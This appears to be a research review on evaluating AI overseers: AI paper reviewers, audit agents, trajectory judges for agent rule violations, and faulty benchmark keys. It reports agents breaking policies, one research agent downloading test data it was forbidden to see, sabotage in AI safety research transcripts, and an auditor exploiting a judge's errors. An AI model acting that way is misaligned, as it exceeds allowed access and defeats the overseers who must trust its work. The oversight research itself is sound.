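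In 2025, the best model on SPOT, OpenAI's o3, found only 21.1% of the errors, and the next best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10.1%. Of the errors o3 reported, only 6.1% were in the answer key.

This precision was low partly because Son and colleagues counted every report outside the answer key as false. Judging by its scores, o3 reported roughly 315 errors, so its precision would have been only about 29% even if it had found all 91 errors in the key. But many of its reports were wrong. When experts checked the models' reports on two of the papers, they found only one real mistake that was missing from the key, a wrong unit that made a surface area 10,000 times too small. In the same paper, o3 wrongly reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, one for the acid before mixing and the other for the final mixture.

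Newer models do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single attempt. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computing power on the difficult ones, found 89.7% with the same model.

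Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, but this comparison exaggerates the progress. The 21.1% covers every type of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. With four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. The newer study also used a different grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

The answers may no longer have been hidden either. The withdrawal notices were public, so a 2026 model could have seen them in training, and the tool uses Google Search to check its final report. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a web search cannot directly reveal a planted error, but concedes that its own benchmark could still be exploited. For example, a system that found the original paper online could compare it with the altered version.

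SPOT's errors occurred naturally, but the way they were selected changed their mix. Authors had to admit each error, which excludes most defensible choices, and readers had to be able to see it in the paper, which probably excludes most omissions. Only two of the 91 errors concern experimental setup, compared with 37 in equations or proofs. Son and colleagues also removed many duplicated images because these would otherwise have dominated the collection.

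Planted and natural errors can complement each other. *To Err Is Human* measured the checker's precision (83%) on natural mistakes and its hit rate (60%) on 90 planted ones. Error seeding then gives an estimate of about 438 mistakes in the 60 papers, or seven per paper, if natural mistakes were as easy to find as planted ones. Litvak proposes a similar correction for each type of error, but notes that it fails for a type that no system ever catches, since the formula would then divide by zero.

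Authors can also confirm errors before publication. Jayaram and colleagues offered Google's tool to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. In surveys, 11.6% of STOC respondents and 35.4% of ICML respondents said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Such confirmed errors could become a useful supply of natural test cases whose answers aren't yet public. However, the tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions and only 857 authors answered the surveys, so these shares may not be typical. Only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

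### Asking experts about each criticism

An evaluator can also ask experts whether each criticism is correct, which requires no list of errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to do this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' human reviewers and some from AI. They judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones, and then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance.

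Human verdicts on papers are a poor answer key for testing AI reviewers, though comparing the two would have been easier than planting errors. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined the three ratings, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper (*p* = 0.009). The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Their recurring weaknesses included poor knowledge of a subfield's usual methods and a tendency to exaggerate minor issues.

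The comparison probably favoured the AI reviewers somewhat. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper and had them support each one with quotations. The human reviewers averaged 8.8 criticisms each, and had written for journal editors without knowing that anyone would score their comments this way. Adding a few small suggestions to a good review lowers the reviewer's average rating, even if the paper's authors find them useful.

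Checking a criticism is easier than finding an error, so these experts were probably more reliable than the reviewers in the journal experiments. About a quarter of the issues raised by AI did not appear in the human reviews. An answer key based on those reviews would have counted these issues as false alarms, but the experts could credit the ones they judged correct. Their ratings still can't show how many errors everyone missed, because measuring that requires planted errors or errors that somebody confirms later.

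Adding more AI reviewers may not fill these gaps. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of cases, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. In Litvak's test, pooling different general-purpose models raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91, but the pool still missed seven deletions after the commercial review tools were added.

### Auditing the research behind a paper

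When an AI agent does the research, an overseer can examine its code and records as well as its report. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes both a research system that records every step and AI "audit agents" that can search those records and answer questions about them.

To test the auditing, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and corrupted 25 of them. In some they changed a number, and in others they removed a caveat or described a check the system had never made. The auditor had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The claims were numbered, so a program could score the labels against the list of corrupted claims without anyone interpreting the auditor's explanations. The researchers repeated this with five different sets of corruptions, and did the same for two other research agents.

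GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as the auditor, found corrupted claims in DiscoveryAgent's report with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the research records and 0.268 when it had only the report. Labelling every claim as misrepresented would have scored 0.67, because half the claims were corrupted. The low score may not reflect poor judgement, because "uncertain" is a sensible answer without the records but counted as a miss.

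The auditors did worse on the other two agents' records, where the evidence was harder to find. In one case, a report gave the share of stars with measurements in one colour band as 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file with the right number. In another case, all three auditors missed that a report no longer included a warning that the same data had been used to choose a model and to evaluate it.

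This task is easier than most auditing because the auditor receives a numbered list of claims and only has to compare each one with the records. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that it measures whether the report matches the records, not whether the science is correct. Judging a whole research record may be much harder. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), two AI models audited each record twice, and each identified only 17 of 33 acts of sabotage, even counting partial identifications. Human auditors together also found 17.

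Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people find errors. They planted 36 errors in a paper about another of the system's projects and gave eight participants an hour each to find them. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
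| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Participants described problems in their own words, so a language model matched their findings to the planted errors. A match required the participant to identify the specific claim that had changed. The model judged each finding five times and gave the same result every time for 53 of the 54. People settled the two doubtful cases.

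Queen and colleagues summarise the result as 14 times as many valid errors. That ratio depends on a single error found by one person in the first group, and one more would have halved it to seven. The groups were also so small that one unusually good or bad reviewer could change a group's average considerably. The difference is large enough to justify a bigger study, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the audit agent, participants found only about 10% of the planted errors.

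The study does not show how many of the unmatched findings were false alarms, and some may have been real problems that nobody planted. In a separate investigation, an audit agent found that the research system had downloaded test data it was not supposed to see.

The choice of errors may also have affected the comparison. Language models proposed 75 errors, and the researchers removed duplicates, errors the models had rated easy, and errors that seemed almost impossible to find in an hour. People without AI help might have caught some of the easy ones.

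The first group also could not use any AI tools or see the saved records, so the benefit may have come from the records, from having any AI assistant, or from the way the audit agent uses the records. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary AI assistant would help to separate these explanations.

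## Rule violations in records of AI agents at work

An overseer may have to read the record of an agent's work to find out whether the agent broke a rule. Researchers call this record a trajectory. It lists, in order, the agent's messages, its tool calls (such as a request to look up an order) and the results the tools returned.

Suppose a shop lets its AI agent refund an order only within 30 days of delivery, and requires it to look up the delivery date first. This is a trajectory from 10 April:

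1. A customer asks for a refund on a $60 kettle.
2. The agent looks up the order. The tool returns the price and a delivery date of 1 March.
3. The agent issues a refund of $60, and the payment tool confirms it.
4. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

The kettle arrived 40 days earlier, so step 3 breaks the rule, although the customer is happy and the payment went through. An evaluator who knows that the shop's database should show no refund can still catch this violation. But if the kettle had arrived 20 days earlier and the agent had skipped step 2, the agent would have broken the rule about checking the date but left the database correct.

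A bad outcome doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule either. An agent that correctly refuses the day-40 refund may leave the customer furious, and a payment system outage can prevent a refund that the rules allow.

### How often a good ending hides a violation

*τ-bench* (2024) tests agents on simulated customer service and scores them by the final state of the database and the messages they sent to the user. The paper notes that a full score doesn't guarantee that an agent followed the rules, since it might have issued a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

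Later estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ², a successor to τ-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of successful runs for GPT-5 and as high as 78% for a Mistral model on airline tasks. But *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in 10 of 189 successful τ² airline runs in one setting and 1 of 152 in another.

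A rate of hidden violations is hard to interpret without knowing which rules were checked, and these studies used different agents and counted different things. The most common violation in *Willful Disobedience* was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which happened in 128 of 140 Claude runs. Another violation was adding $248 and $259 correctly without using the required calculator. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* counted only violations of the clauses that its researchers had written as code, and a forbidden change to the database often made the run fail anyway. The same study found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs on AgentDojo, another set of agent tasks.

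### Building a labelled record

The evaluator can edit a trajectory that breaks no rules. For example, a refund for a kettle that arrived on 21 March was legitimate, but changing the arrival date to 1 March makes it a violation. The evaluator then has a matched pair and knows exactly what changed. But if the agent's last message still says the kettle arrived 20 days ago, the record contradicts itself, and an overseer can flag it without knowing the rule.

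Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, reduced this problem by rerunning the edited steps. A script that always follows the rules handles requests at a simulated support desk. A program then changes one of the script's calls and replays the list of calls, so the later results come from the simulated tools rather than being written by hand. One inconsistency remained in 75 of the 300 faulty records, where the closing reply stated the authorised refund although the agent had refunded the full price. When a language model ran the desk instead of the script, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually refunded.

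An evaluator can also cause the agent to make an error. *Aegis* (2025) describes altering an agent's input or replacing one of its actions in a task it had previously completed. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), the researchers used the prompt to instruct the agent to make an error. If the run failed, they labelled the step containing that error as the decisive mistake. The rest of the record then follows more naturally from the error. The label could still be wrong if the agent recovered from the planted mistake and failed because of a later one.

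Collecting natural violations avoids traces of editing, but the choice of records can still leave a clue to the answer. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) labelled old τ-bench runs against several rules, including one about spending. Only 22 of the 221 records that complied with the spending rule contained a completed charge or refund. An overseer could therefore do well by flagging every record that contained one. In the refund example, that would mean flagging every refund regardless of its date.

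Collecting natural records may also yield too few sound ones. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports at least one violation in 151 of 163 runs by a small Qwen model on τ³-bench, the next version of the benchmark. The remaining 12 runs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, and people may flag records more or less readily when violations are this common.

The evaluator can instead keep the record and change the rule. Under a 60-day limit, the day-40 refund becomes legitimate. Both items use the same record, so the overseer can't tell them apart by how suspicious it looks. *SingGuard* (2026) describes similar edits for safety filters, such as adding an exemption or narrowing a rule's scope, followed by a check that the new label agrees with the new text. With agent records, the evaluator also has to look for traces of the old rule. If the agent wrote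 "our 30-day limit has passed, but I'll make an exception," the record would make no sense under a 60-day limit.

Some overseers don't notice when a rule changes. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tested a model on 30 actions whose correct label flipped with the rule and 30 controls whose label stayed the same. The model labeled each action "compliant" or "violation" and gave a separate safety verdict. Its labels were correct under both rules for all the controls but only 21 of the 30 flipped actions. When the limit on keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, it still labeled all six affected actions compliant. Its safety verdicts were right for all 30 flipped actions, but it called six controls unsafe even though they kept data for a permitted 14 days, an error that a test without controls would have missed.

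Another version of this test deletes a rule. *LPG* (2026) removed only the rule that each unsafe sample had broken, which made the sample safe. A specialised policy checker changed its verdict in 36% of cases, and two other models changed theirs in 64% and 82%.

### Establishing what happened

A final-state check and a set of coded rules can give different answers about the same refund:

| What the agent did | Final database state | Rules applied to each action |
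|---|---|---|
| Refunded on day 40 | Caught | Caught |
| Refunded on day 20 without checking the date | Missed | Caught |
| Refunded properly, then promised a voucher that doesn't exist | Missed | Missed, unless a rule covers the reply |

Coded rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but someone has to think of them. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every planted fault of four types but none of the other two types, which were inventing a promise in the reply and looking up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. A further rule that required a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 model-run desk records that had passed the original rules.

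Mistakes in the code are another risk. For *Write Once, Check Many*, the researchers wrote two independent versions of the rules and read the trajectory wherever the two versions disagreed.

A language model can label violations when a rule is hard to code, but its labels can be very inaccurate. In *PROBE* (2026), two people labelled 208 instances of four rules and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.985 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The model judge matched their verdict only 39.6% of the time. The study also trained an auditor to provoke violations in other agents, and under one training method the auditor exploited the judge's mistakes. On one rule, the number of violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a coded check confirmed none of them.

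Expert annotators can handle rules that nobody has coded. They can also say which step was at fault, but they need a definition of an error to do so. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a step is an error if the agent commits to a decision, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it moves the task off any path that could still solve it. The agent in the refund example had seen the delivery date, so step 3 was wrong on the evidence. If the tool had returned a false date, the agent would not be to blame. But the last condition fits failed tasks better than broken rules, because the day-40 refund did exactly what the customer had asked.

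Omissions are harder to assign to a single step. If the agent issues a refund without looking up the date, the error could be placed at the refund or at the point where the lookup should have happened. When a run stopped early, Mohammadi labelled the last step the agent took as the error, so a judge that named the missing next step was marked wrong. *OpenClawBench* (2026) sends records for review when it is unclear where the error began, and keeps the unresolved ones in a separate group instead of discarding them, which avoids over-cleaning.

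### What the main benchmarks label

τ-bench scores agents, but researchers have reused its records to test overseers. These three benchmarks label the records directly:

| Benchmark | What the label says | Size | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | Whether a record breaks a given rule | 59,997 pairs of a record and a rule | About 90% accuracy |
| TRAIL | The type and location of each error | 148 records, 841 errors | 11% with both correct |
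| Who&When | The agent and step that made a run fail | 184 failed runs | 53.5% for the agent, 14.2% for the step |

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicyGuardBench, which was built from 733 records of web browsing. GPT-4o proposed two or three rules for each record, and the researchers also paired the rules with other records. A language model labelled most pairs by imitating human annotators, and people reviewed the uncertain ones. In a later check of 287 pairs, human labels matched the original labels 89.8% of the time.

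To balance the set, the researchers added random rules from the same field that the agent in a record had not broken. These rules may be easy to recognize, because a rule about deleting accounts, for example, is clearly unbroken if nobody in the record deletes anything. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89.8% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.5%. Human agreement was at about the same level, so some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels.

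The researchers' own small model scored about the same, but 90% of its errors were missed violations. If its test had the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, the model missed roughly one violation in five and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the pairs without violations.

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had four experts mark errors in the records of a research agent and a coding agent. The researchers report high agreement between annotators on a separate set of 63 records. Most of the errors occurred naturally, but the researchers gave the coding agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to bring out more mistakes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts on both the type and location of an error only 11% of the time.

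That measure is strict because the types overlap. In one TRAIL record, the agent printed an entire output although its instructions limited it to 500 characters. The annotators called this a failure to handle context, but the benchmark also has a category for not following instructions. An overseer who chose that category would be marked as missing the violation despite having found it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset that covers 127 multi-agent systems. Because every run failed, the dataset can test whether an overseer finds the decisive step, but not whether the overseer raises false alarms on successful runs. The 14.2% in the table was the best result in 2025.

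Newer models do much better under the same protocol. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named it in about half. The best method based on a run's structure named it in 21.1%. The figures from the two years aren't strictly comparable, because *CatchBench* shortened each step to 1,500 characters and newer models may have seen the public labels in training.

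### Noticing a violation and finding it

A judge can score well on faulty records without detecting any faults. Mohammadi tested a model with 14 billion parameters on faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, showing it only the customer's request and that reply. The model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty records, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the fault-free versions just as often, because the text it saw was identical. The difference between the two rates, which Mohammadi calls paired discrimination, was zero.

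When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 sound records. It was much worse at spotting an invented promise in the reply. Of the four promises, it caught a voucher offered as an apology all eight times but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined, so a test that used only the voucher would have shown a perfect hit rate.

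Some judges can locate the fault in a faulty record but can't tell faulty records from sound ones. A model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of Mohammadi's 400 records, including all the sound ones. It named the right step for 222 of the 297 faults it flagged. The model would be useless for deciding which refunds to investigate, but it might help someone who already knew that a refund was improper.

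An overseer can name the right step without understanding the fault. For example, it could point to step 3 of the refund just because the amount looked wrong. In *TrajAudit* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro located the exact faulty step in 55.9% of coding runs but justified its answer correctly in 45.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 located fewer, but a higher share of its justifications (52.9%) was correct.

The score also depends on how exact the answer has to be. With a margin of three steps, Gemini's score rose from 55.9% to 70.6%. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tests seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and accepts an answer up to three steps before the labelled step. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 66% on τ²-bench but only from 13% to 26% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. A three-step margin would cover almost the whole refund record, so it makes sense only for much longer records.

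### Long records, several violations and ambiguous rules

Longer records produce more false alarms and take more reading. If an overseer checks each call separately, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging it, it will flag 14% of sound records with 15 calls and 39% of those with 50. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a system that checks calls separately, on records that average 15 calls. To limit false alarms, the system reviews each suspected violation again before it flags the record.

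Some actions also break a rule only in combination. Wen, Mo and colleagues give the example of an agent that may spend no more than $200 and buys several items that are each within the limit but together exceed it. An overseer has to keep a running total to catch this. Violations can also hide each other. If the shop's agent noticed its mistake after the day-40 refund and charged the customer's card $60 without permission, the balance would be correct again despite the two violations.

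Tests with one error per record leave out records with several, although TRAIL's natural records contain 5.7 errors on average. *ParaRecover* (2026) has one level where each record contains a single recent error and another where it contains several errors or one that has spread through later steps. Both levels mix natural and injected errors, so an evaluator can vary the number of errors without relying entirely on planted ones.

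A rule can also be ambiguous. If the shop's policy says only "within 30 days", a customer who ordered the kettle 40 days ago and received it 28 days ago may or may not qualify. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found seven airline tasks in the τ-bench family whose supposedly correct answer depended on how an ambiguous rule was read. The makers of τ³-bench revised all seven by changing the instructions for individual tasks. Two tasks under the same clause ended up with opposite answers, since a workaround was allowed in one and refused in the other, although one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both.

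Rewording even an unambiguous rule can make an overseer worse at detecting violations. In *Write Once, Check Many*, a model reading the raw records had an AUROC of 75% on a rule about cancelling retail orders. When the researchers paraphrased the rule, the model gave all 152 records the same suspicion score, so its AUROC fell to 50%.

### Whether short records overstate performance

There is some direct evidence that models make more errors on longer records, but it is thin. In PolicyGuardBench, the researchers' small model was wrong on 10.0% of pairs with records of more than nine steps and 8.4% of pairs with shorter records. The test contains 12,000 pairs but only about 147 different records, so a few difficult records could account for much of the gap. The records also average just nine actions, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

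Mohammadi's results suggest a larger problem with planted, single-fault records, which is that they can make a judge look more reliable than it is. The step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. When a model ran the support desk itself, the coded rules and outcome check found 13 faulty runs, all early stops, but the judge flagged only 6 of them. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. None of the planted faults included such a reply. The judge also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that passed the checks. These flags may not be false alarms, because each run repeated a call and the checks can't detect a repeated call made in place of the required one.

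Thirteen runs is a small sample, and the same model both ran the desk and judged it. The natural runs were not especially long, so the drop probably comes more from how the faults arose than from length, as with the natural bugs in code. To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator could place the same day-40 refund in records of 5, 50 and 500 steps taken from real work, and pair each with an otherwise identical record that breaks no rule. A second set with several violations per record would test whether the overseer stops looking after it finds the first.

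## When the answer key is wrong

Suppose an evaluator has 100 programs labelled sound, but 10 contain flaws that nobody noticed. A perfect overseer flags only those 10. Its false-alarm rate is 10% according to the answer key, but the true rate is zero.

The damage grows as the overseer improves. If *m* is the share of "sound" items that are really flawed, *h* is the overseer's real hit rate and *f* is its real false-alarm rate, the evaluator will measure a false-alarm rate of

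(1 − *m*)*f* + *mh*.

With *m* at 10%, three overseers would get these results:

| Overseer | Real hit rate | Real false-alarm rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reviewer | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Same reviewer with a good assistant | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Perfect overseer | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The assistant triples the hit rate and causes no extra false alarms, but the measured false-alarm rate rises by six percentage points. The perfect overseer also has a higher measured false-alarm rate than the weak reviewer. If the evaluator used the perfect overseer's measured rate to predict its performance at 1% prevalence, they would conclude that only about 9% of its flags were correct, when in fact all of them would be.

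The formula assumes that the overseer finds the unnoticed flaws as easily as the recorded ones. The unnoticed flaws are probably harder to find, since the people who wrote the key missed them. The penalty would then fall mainly on overseers who are better than those people, which is the kind that researchers in scalable oversight are trying to produce.

Labeling mistakes among the items marked flawed do similar harm. If 10 of 100 programs marked flawed are actually sound, a perfect overseer's measured hit rate is 90%, while an overseer who flags everything scores 100%.

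### Sound items that contain flaws

Evaluators who plant errors often assume that the rest of the work is sound. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a language model insert one, three, five or nine security vulnerabilities into long source files from GitHub, then asked five models to list them all. They assumed that the original files had no vulnerabilities, and acknowledged that a model would lose points for correctly reporting one that was already there.

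This assumption seems to have barely lowered the models' scores. Precision was at or very near 100% in most of the tests, so the models rarely reported anything outside the key. That is surprising for thousands of files of public code, and it is one reason to treat the figures with care. Another is that one model's published results for Python and C are identical.

The key could also list vulnerabilities that aren't in the code. It includes every vulnerability that the inserting model was told to add, and Pushkar and colleagues don't describe checking that the model added them all. Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files that were supposed to contain one, and 46% in C files that were supposed to contain nine. It may have stopped looking too soon, as the paper suggests, but some of the vulnerabilities counted as missed may never have been added.

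Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found real defects in items that were supposed to be clean. The single-author preprint tests Dong's own system, CrossAudit, in which a model from one company reads work by a model from another and decides whether to block it. Ordinary code runs the checks that need no judgement. An AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. Models also did all the rating, so no human has checked the paper's judgements about its own labels.

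One of the studies tested whether CrossAudit could catch wrong scientific results. Each item contained a program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report that cited a source for every number. There were 74 clean items and 74 faulty ones. In 49 of the faulty items, the report, results file and log did not all match. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three.

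The coded check, which compares each number with its cited source, flagged all 49 inconsistent items and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. The auditing model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound explanation for 21. In one case, it worked out from the code that the answer should be 1, not the 1,000 given in the report.

The auditing model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean items, an apparent false-alarm rate of 16%. But when Dong checked each flag, eight were correct. For example, some reports stated that the program had run on the inputs in a particular file, when the inputs were written into the command. The other four flags rested on bad calculations or a syntax error that didn't exist. After correction for defects like these in the supposedly clean items, the false-alarm rate is about 6%.

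A second study used 280 small tables of scientific data, half of them with an injected fault such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A checking program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. The auditing model flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together they flagged 112 faulty tables, because the model caught some mixed units and swapped columns that the program had missed. It flagged one table because three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6. But it missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, faults that can only be found by comparing many rows.

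All four flags on clean tables asked for fuller descriptions of the columns in one dataset. An evaluator could reasonably count these as either false alarms or fair criticism. But another model in the same study flagged 67 of the clean tables, and for at least 48 of them it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows. Reading the flags can therefore confirm that an overseer is unreliable, as well as expose mistakes in the key.

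In the third study, which used scientific code, the evaluator's mistake was in the task description. Each program carried out one step of a larger research problem, but the description opened with the whole problem. Over eight readings, the auditing model flagged 87.7% of 81 defective programs and 68.7% of 150 correct ones. It objected, accurately, that some of the correct programs didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the description to ask only for the step, the false-alarm rate on the same programs fell to 36.0% and the hit rate to 72.8%. Some of the lost hits had probably been the same objection, made without finding the program's actual defect.

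### Flaws that the specification never ruled out

The remaining false alarms on scientific code included real differences between the code and its description, and contradictions in the benchmark's instructions. Dong cites an independent expert audit that found the benchmark rejects some correct solutions. Some of the 81 "defective" programs may therefore be correct.

This problem is easier to see in the paper's main study, which used short Python functions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the functions, and the evaluator labelled one defective if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra then read 110 defective functions and 150 correct ones eight times each. A function counted as flagged if any reading flagged it. The hit rate rose from 10.7% for one reading to 30.0% for eight, at a false-alarm rate of 16.0%. Pooling 20 readings from three models raised the hit rate to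 48.2% and the false-alarm rate to 36.0%.

None of the 20 readings flagged the other 57 defects. Two models then judged whether each function's description determined the answer the hidden test expected, and agreed that for 44 of the 57 it did not. The empty list in `last_page` would be a similar case if a hidden test expected 0, and an overseer who passed that function would not have made a mistake.

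The figure of 44 is rough. One of the two raters was the agent that ran the study, which had written the criteria and knew which claim was at stake. Under earlier criteria, 46 of the same 57 had counted as ordinary edge cases that the visible tests didn't cover. A third model, which answered a slightly different question, called 38 of the 57 undetermined, but it contradicted itself on four of 11 repeated items. Another paper provides some outside support, having already listed 12 of the programming problems as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of those 12 were among the defects, and the two raters had called nine of the 11 undetermined.

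Altogether, the two raters called 68 of the 110 defects undetermined. Removing those defects would raise the hit rate of the pooled readings from 48% to 69% (29 of the remaining 42), because the raters gave this label to 77% of the missed defects but only 45% of the caught ones. The removal would be label repair if the raters are right, but over-cleaning if they often mistook hard problems for undetermined ones.

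Rewriting the descriptions is risky too. For 32 of the undetermined defects, Dong had a model add the missing rule after seeing the inputs on which the function failed, but not the expected answers. In 23 cases the new rule contradicted the hidden tests. After the rewrites, the auditing model explained the actual failure in nine cases, up from none, and in all nine the new rule agreed with the tests. So a rewrite can add the wrong rule, and even a correct rule may reveal to the overseer where the defect is.

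A faulty key can also make natural errors seem harder to find than they are, as simulator artefacts did in Mahmud's hardware study. In eight readings, CrossAudit's auditing model blocked 90 of 92 functions with planted bugs but only 33 of the 110 with natural ones. The two sets shared no programming problems, and most of the natural bugs are disputed, so this gap is weak evidence of how realistic the planted bugs were.

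The labels on the correct functions held up better. Dong repeated the eight readings, and this time the model flagged 20 of the 150 functions. Nine of the flags included no usable input. For the other 11, the function and a reference solution both ran on the inputs mentioned in the flag, and their outputs disagreed in two cases and agreed in nine. Agreement on a few inputs doesn't prove that a function is correct, but there is little sign that errors in the key caused most of the false alarms.

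### How common faulty keys are

Widely used benchmarks can have many wrong labels even after careful review. Three engineers had checked each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

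The audit covered only problems that o3 found difficult, so that share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one example, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. If an evaluator used solutions that failed those tests as flawed items, some of them would correctly fix the bug described. An overseer who approved those solutions would appear to have missed an error.

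Faulty tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew of the option from the software's release notes. An overseer could likewise agree with a wrong label from memory rather than judgement.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its full code repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A parallel review of the same 286 tasks, with five software engineers on each, classed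 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best pass rate on the benchmark was 80.3%, so if 34.1% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed some of them. Some tests are too weak and let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. In a test of overseers, such a solution would be a flawed item labeled "sound", and a reviewer who noticed what was missing would be scored as raising a false alarm.

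### Using models to audit the key

Reviews by five or six engineers are expensive. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, BenchGuard. A language model receives the four parts of a task together: the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring script and the description of the computing environment. It checks each part, looks for conflicts between them, and merges findings that a single fix would resolve. For each finding, it cites the relevant lines, suggests a repair and gives a confidence level.

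The method found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions specified a different file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the AI agent had to list drugs in a chemical notation, but the scoring script looked for ordinary drug names. Human reviewers had missed both defects over several rounds of review. An expert who reads only the instructions or only the script can easily miss such a conflict.

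These 12 defects can't show how many others the method missed, since the method itself found them. A better test used 50 biology tasks that experts had independently reviewed. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. The best single model exactly matched 13 of the issues, and five models together matched 20. The whole audit cost less than $15.

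The five models produced 383 findings, and 272 of them didn't match any issue the experts had found. Tu and colleagues considered only 24 of these to be strong evidence of a real inconsistency. Many of the 24 were duplicates, so they covered only five tasks. Most of the rest were complaints about scoring with no demonstrated effect, disputes about defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had. An evaluator who acted on every finding would remove much of the judgement that the tasks require.

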